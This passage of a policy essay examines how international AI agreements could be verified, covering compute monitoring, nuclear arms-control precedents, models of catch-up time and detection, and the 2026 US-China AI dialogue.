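American officials applied a similar test to nuclear treaties. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a 1989 assessment of START, the treaty then being negotiated to cut American and Soviet long-range weapons. Under that assessment, officials had three distinct tasks: to collect information, judge whether any cheating mattered, and have countermeasures ready in time.

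The state in the earlier example needed twelve months to turn a civilian model into a guided weapon, or eight with AI coding tools. If inspectors visit every three months, need two more months to be sure of what they have found, and their governments then need five months to agree on sanctions and impose them, the response could take up to ten months. That is soon enough in the twelve-month case but two months too late in the eight-month case. No government could respond in time to a cyberattack that takes hours to prepare, so defenders have to repair their systems beforehand.

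A state's conversion time starts when it decides to build a weapon. Before then, its civilian projects may shorten that time without breaking any rule an inspector could enforce. Other governments could still use monitoring to learn how short the conversion time has become, and so how quickly they would have to act.

### What monitors can and cannot see

Daley thinks large training runs are reasonable to monitor for now, because they need thousands of advanced chips and leave evidence before the model is finished.

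He works through a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set amount of computing power before it began. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run technical office would compare the records with chip inventories and ask to visit if something looked wrong. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was about to train.

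| What monitors could check | What they would learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and inventories | How much computing power a country has | What anyone runs on the chips |
| Power use, cooling and construction | Where the large data centres are | Whether the work is civilian or military |
| Data-centre records | When large jobs ran, and on how many chips | Why somebody ordered the work |
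| Declared training runs | That a large new model is coming | What anyone will later tune it to do |

Tuning is especially hard to monitor because it needs little equipment. The Zhousidun detector was tuned on ten old graphics chips, far too few for any system that watches large clusters to notice. Letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers also involves no training run to declare.

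Better algorithms weaken the monitoring more gradually. If they halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a limit of 10^26 operations would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 when the limit was set. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a cap on training compute would not pause AI, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms under it. A developer could also split one large run among several companies, each staying below the limit.

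Nuclear inspectors could often settle a doubt with a physical measurement. For example, a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Researchers are trying to read an AI model's inner workings, but they have no method whose results all experts would accept as conclusive.

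Even good physical evidence may not convince everyone. An article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy describes how American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. According to the article, there will probably be nothing like those filters for advanced AI, and governments will probably recognise a rival's breakthrough only gradually.

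### Why better monitoring may reduce access

Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn how to attack that state. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no amount of monitoring can do both.

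One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors wanted access to the security services they suspected of hiding weapons, but those services also protected Saddam Hussein from a coup. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of the services' buildings. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on the services. Saddam's fear of the inspectors was therefore partly reasonable, whether or not he had weapons to hide.

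Daley argues that AI could make this trade-off worse. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask for records of how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Those records could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Analysts with good AI tools could combine even a few of these records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out a laboratory's schedule. They could also keep the data and analyse it again in five years with better tools.

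A state that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival will then be less sure that the state is complying and will ask for more access, which increases the state's fear. In this way, better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach.

Domestic opponents of an agreement can add to the pressure, because science alone cannot decide how much uncertainty a government should accept. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. Opponents of a full ban could also correctly point out that a large underground cavity would muffle an explosion, but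 estimates of how easily a country could cheat this way depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls "filterability", is for monitors to collect evidence of compliance in a form that excludes other secrets. For example, a chip might produce a mathematical proof that a run stayed below the limit without disclosing anything about the model. The inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks. Daley accepts that nobody has shown filterability could work for a whole agreement against a hostile state, and that some information would always leak.

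He also proposes that experts both sides trust should test possible ways of cheating. They would agree on their assumptions in advance, have others repeat the tests, and publish their conclusions but not the methods. A politician who demanded more inspections would then need tested evidence rather than a hypothetical trick. Joint trials could begin before any negotiation, as they did for nuclear tests, but scientists spent two decades on that work, and AI would need much shorter rounds.

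Finally, Daley wants monitoring to continue during training, with a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run and penalties that increase in steps. It would be too late if inspectors discovered a forbidden run only after the developer had finished and copied the model.

Daley's account of how fear and monitoring reinforce each other is persuasive, but it is a prediction drawn from nuclear history, because no agreement of this kind exists for AI. His proposals also depend on both countries wanting to be warned about each other. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival notice. Even if carried out perfectly, the proposals would do little about a state that declared all its training runs and later tuned a finished model for weapons work.

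### How more chips can shorten the warning time

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of how long a country would have to react if its rival secretly broke an agreement to pause advanced AI. In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

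Here δ is the share of the gap that borrowed knowledge closes each month, about 10.6 per cent. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to borrow as it gets closer, so it slows down and takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Suppose both countries pause, and the follower secretly restarts. The next table shows how long it would need to catch up, depending on when it restarts. The last two columns follow from Gan's assumptions that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power.

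| Start of secret work | Time to catch up | Computing power since the pause began | Research capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12.00 months | 1 times | 1 times |
| Month 6 | 10.25 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Month 12 | 8.61 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| Month 18 | 7.10 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Month 24 | 5.74 months | 16 times | 4 times |

The capability gap is the same in every row, but the catch-up time falls because both countries keep installing chips for their customers during the pause. A laboratory that starts secret research after a year has four times the computing power it would have had on the first day, so its own research is twice as fast. The catch-up time falls by less than half because extra chips don't speed up borrowing from the leader.

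An inspection schedule that works early in a pause can therefore fail later. If the follower began secret work on the first day of the pause and the leader discovered it ten months later, the leader would still be ahead. If the work began a year into the pause and again went undiscovered for ten months, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

Monitoring must also detect a violation early enough for a government to respond. Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, partly because the fastest any large AI data centre has been built so far is about four months. If the leader had to give that notice before restarting its own research, it would have less than two months to discover cheating that began two years into Gan's pause (5.74 − 4 = 1.74). Negotiators could avoid this by letting a country respond to a violation immediately.

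In Gan's main example, both governments would accept the cost of monitoring until month 18.9. Halving the cost extends this to month 31.8, but if it doubled, they would never agree to monitoring. Monitoring needs only about a 32 per cent chance of catching the follower in time to make cheating unattractive, because that risk cancels the expected gain. But if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three, so this level of monitoring gives poor protection against a government that miscalculates or is desperate.

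All these figures rest on assumptions. The six-month lag and the initial 12 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model to them. He assumed the growth in computing power. He also chose how much each country values survival and control, and says there is no evidence for those values. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it would initially need 4.4 months to catch up.

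The model also leaves out false alarms. The only downside of monitoring it includes is the resources used, so it omits the danger of espionage that Coe and Vaynman describe. Including that danger would probably make cooperation end sooner.

Although catching up with a rival's AI is also different from building a weapon, the reasoning applies to a civilian build-up, because a state that keeps adding chips for ordinary business may later be able to do military research faster. In Gan's model, freezing the number of chips would stop the catch-up time from falling, and chips are among the easier things to count. But a freeze would limit every hospital and company that wanted more computing power, so governments would find it much harder to accept than a pause in research at a few laboratories.

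### A ten-year contest between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a contest between technologies that help a state build a nuclear weapon secretly, such as AI and 3D printing, and technologies that help others find out, such as heat-sensing satellites and software that searches trade records.

They give each group a score on an abstract scale. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20. Detection improves in jumps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have usually improved their methods after a crisis. Concealment improves steadily, since companies develop much of the technology for other customers. In the "limited AI" scenario, t years from the start, its score is

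P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

The concealment score passes the detectors' 55 points at about year 6.3. The upgrade in year 7 raises the detectors to 59 points, against 60 for concealment, and the gap then widens again.

Allison and Herzog convert the gap into a chance of detection and assume that a state somewhere in the world secretly tries to build a bomb about once every 20 years. This gives an average of 0.17 undetected attempts in ten years, which implies a 16 per cent chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.17)). Nearly all of that risk comes after the detectors have lost their lead.

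Faster progress in AI raises the risk. The chance is 23 per cent if concealment technology doubles roughly every two years, and 33 per cent if it doubles every seven months. By the same formula, the detectors would lose their lead at about year 4.4 in the first case and year 1.1 in the second. Three larger and earlier improvements in detection would cut the 16 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but would lower the 33 per cent by only about one percentage point. If governments also became bolder as detection weakened, the chance in the fastest case would reach 76 per cent.

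Nobody has measured the starting scores, the sizes of the jumps or the growth rates. Allison and Herzog chose values they considered plausible, and they present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. The results depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, they get a rate of one attempt in 20 years by assuming that ten capable states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in any year. They also calculate a rate of 0.11 attempts a year from four secret programmes discovered since 1991, although two of those began before 1991. That rate would raise the 16 per cent to about 31 per cent.

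The limited scenario also assumes that AI levels off at roughly the ability of a good graduate student. The AI systems of late 2026 have probably passed that level in programming, though there is less evidence that they have in weapons engineering. On the other hand, inspectors can use commercial satellites and AI too, so detection may improve more smoothly than the model assumes. The model's most useful result is probably that early investment in detection helps a lot if concealment technology improves slowly, but does little if concealment improves very fast.

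### Watching a known site and finding an unknown one

Inspectors have usually done better at sites they know about than at hidden ones. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared sites and materials, and it largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. An agreement called the Additional Protocol then gave the agency wider powers, but only in countries that accept it.

At a known data centre, monitors can count the chips, set up tamper-evident records and ask about unusual activity. These methods could show fairly well whether a large undeclared training run had taken place. They would help much less in determining whether a permitted job served a civilian or a military purpose.

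Monitors have to know where to look to find a secret data centre, but a large one is difficult to hide completely. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site takes 12 months. Even if a builder finished in four, a satellite that passed over every week would photograph the site about 17 times.

Recognising an undeclared cluster is harder. Suppose a country has 5,000 large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and one contains an undeclared cluster. If analysts correctly flag 95 per cent of undeclared clusters but also flag 2 per cent of ordinary buildings, they will produce about 100 false alarms for one real site. Inspectors would have to visit about 100 innocent companies, each with its own secrets to protect. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, but across a whole economy.

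Chip sales records could help inspectors search for a hidden build-up. If manufacturers had sold a million advanced chips to a country, inspectors who could find only 980,000 would know to look for the other 20,000. But some of the missing chips might have broken or gone abroad, and the records would not show where the rest were.

A small site may leave too little evidence to find. Allison and Herzog note that scientists can carry out the last stages of nuclear weapons work in small laboratories, which is why inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium production. States can also tune an AI model for military use in a small room, but AI has no scarce material for inspectors to monitor instead. States may also use AI to hide larger sites. According to the Modern War Institute article, AI is likely to improve camouflage, decoys and fake images as well as surveillance.

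On this evidence, foreign governments would probably notice a very large secret training site if they were looking and had reliable chip records, but they would probably miss a ministry quietly adapting a declared civilian model for weapons work. If the weapon were a missile, they might still notice the purchases and test flights and have some time to respond. They might not learn of a cyberattack until it happened.

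### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China announced a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was due to meet by November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also announced a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

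On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". An exchange about testing could lead to the joint trials that Daley recommends, although Bessent did not propose any.

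Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough, though according to the Chinese account they promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes China's official news agency, Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Either promise would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't see whether an officer reviewed an AI system's recommendation or merely approved it.

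None of these accounts mentions an obligation to declare chips or training runs, or to admit inspectors. A binding international system also looks unlikely while Trump is president. He rejected any form of global AI regulation in a speech in Shenzhen the same day, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026).

The dispute over chips could also make monitoring harder. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the summit. In Gan's model, such restrictions can give the leader more time by slowing the follower's research. But they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy chips secretly, which would make chip records less reliable.

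The incident channel could still help with one part of the timing test. A government that saw something alarming could ask about it at once, and might then decide more quickly how to respond. But the channel does not give either country a new way to notice the problem.
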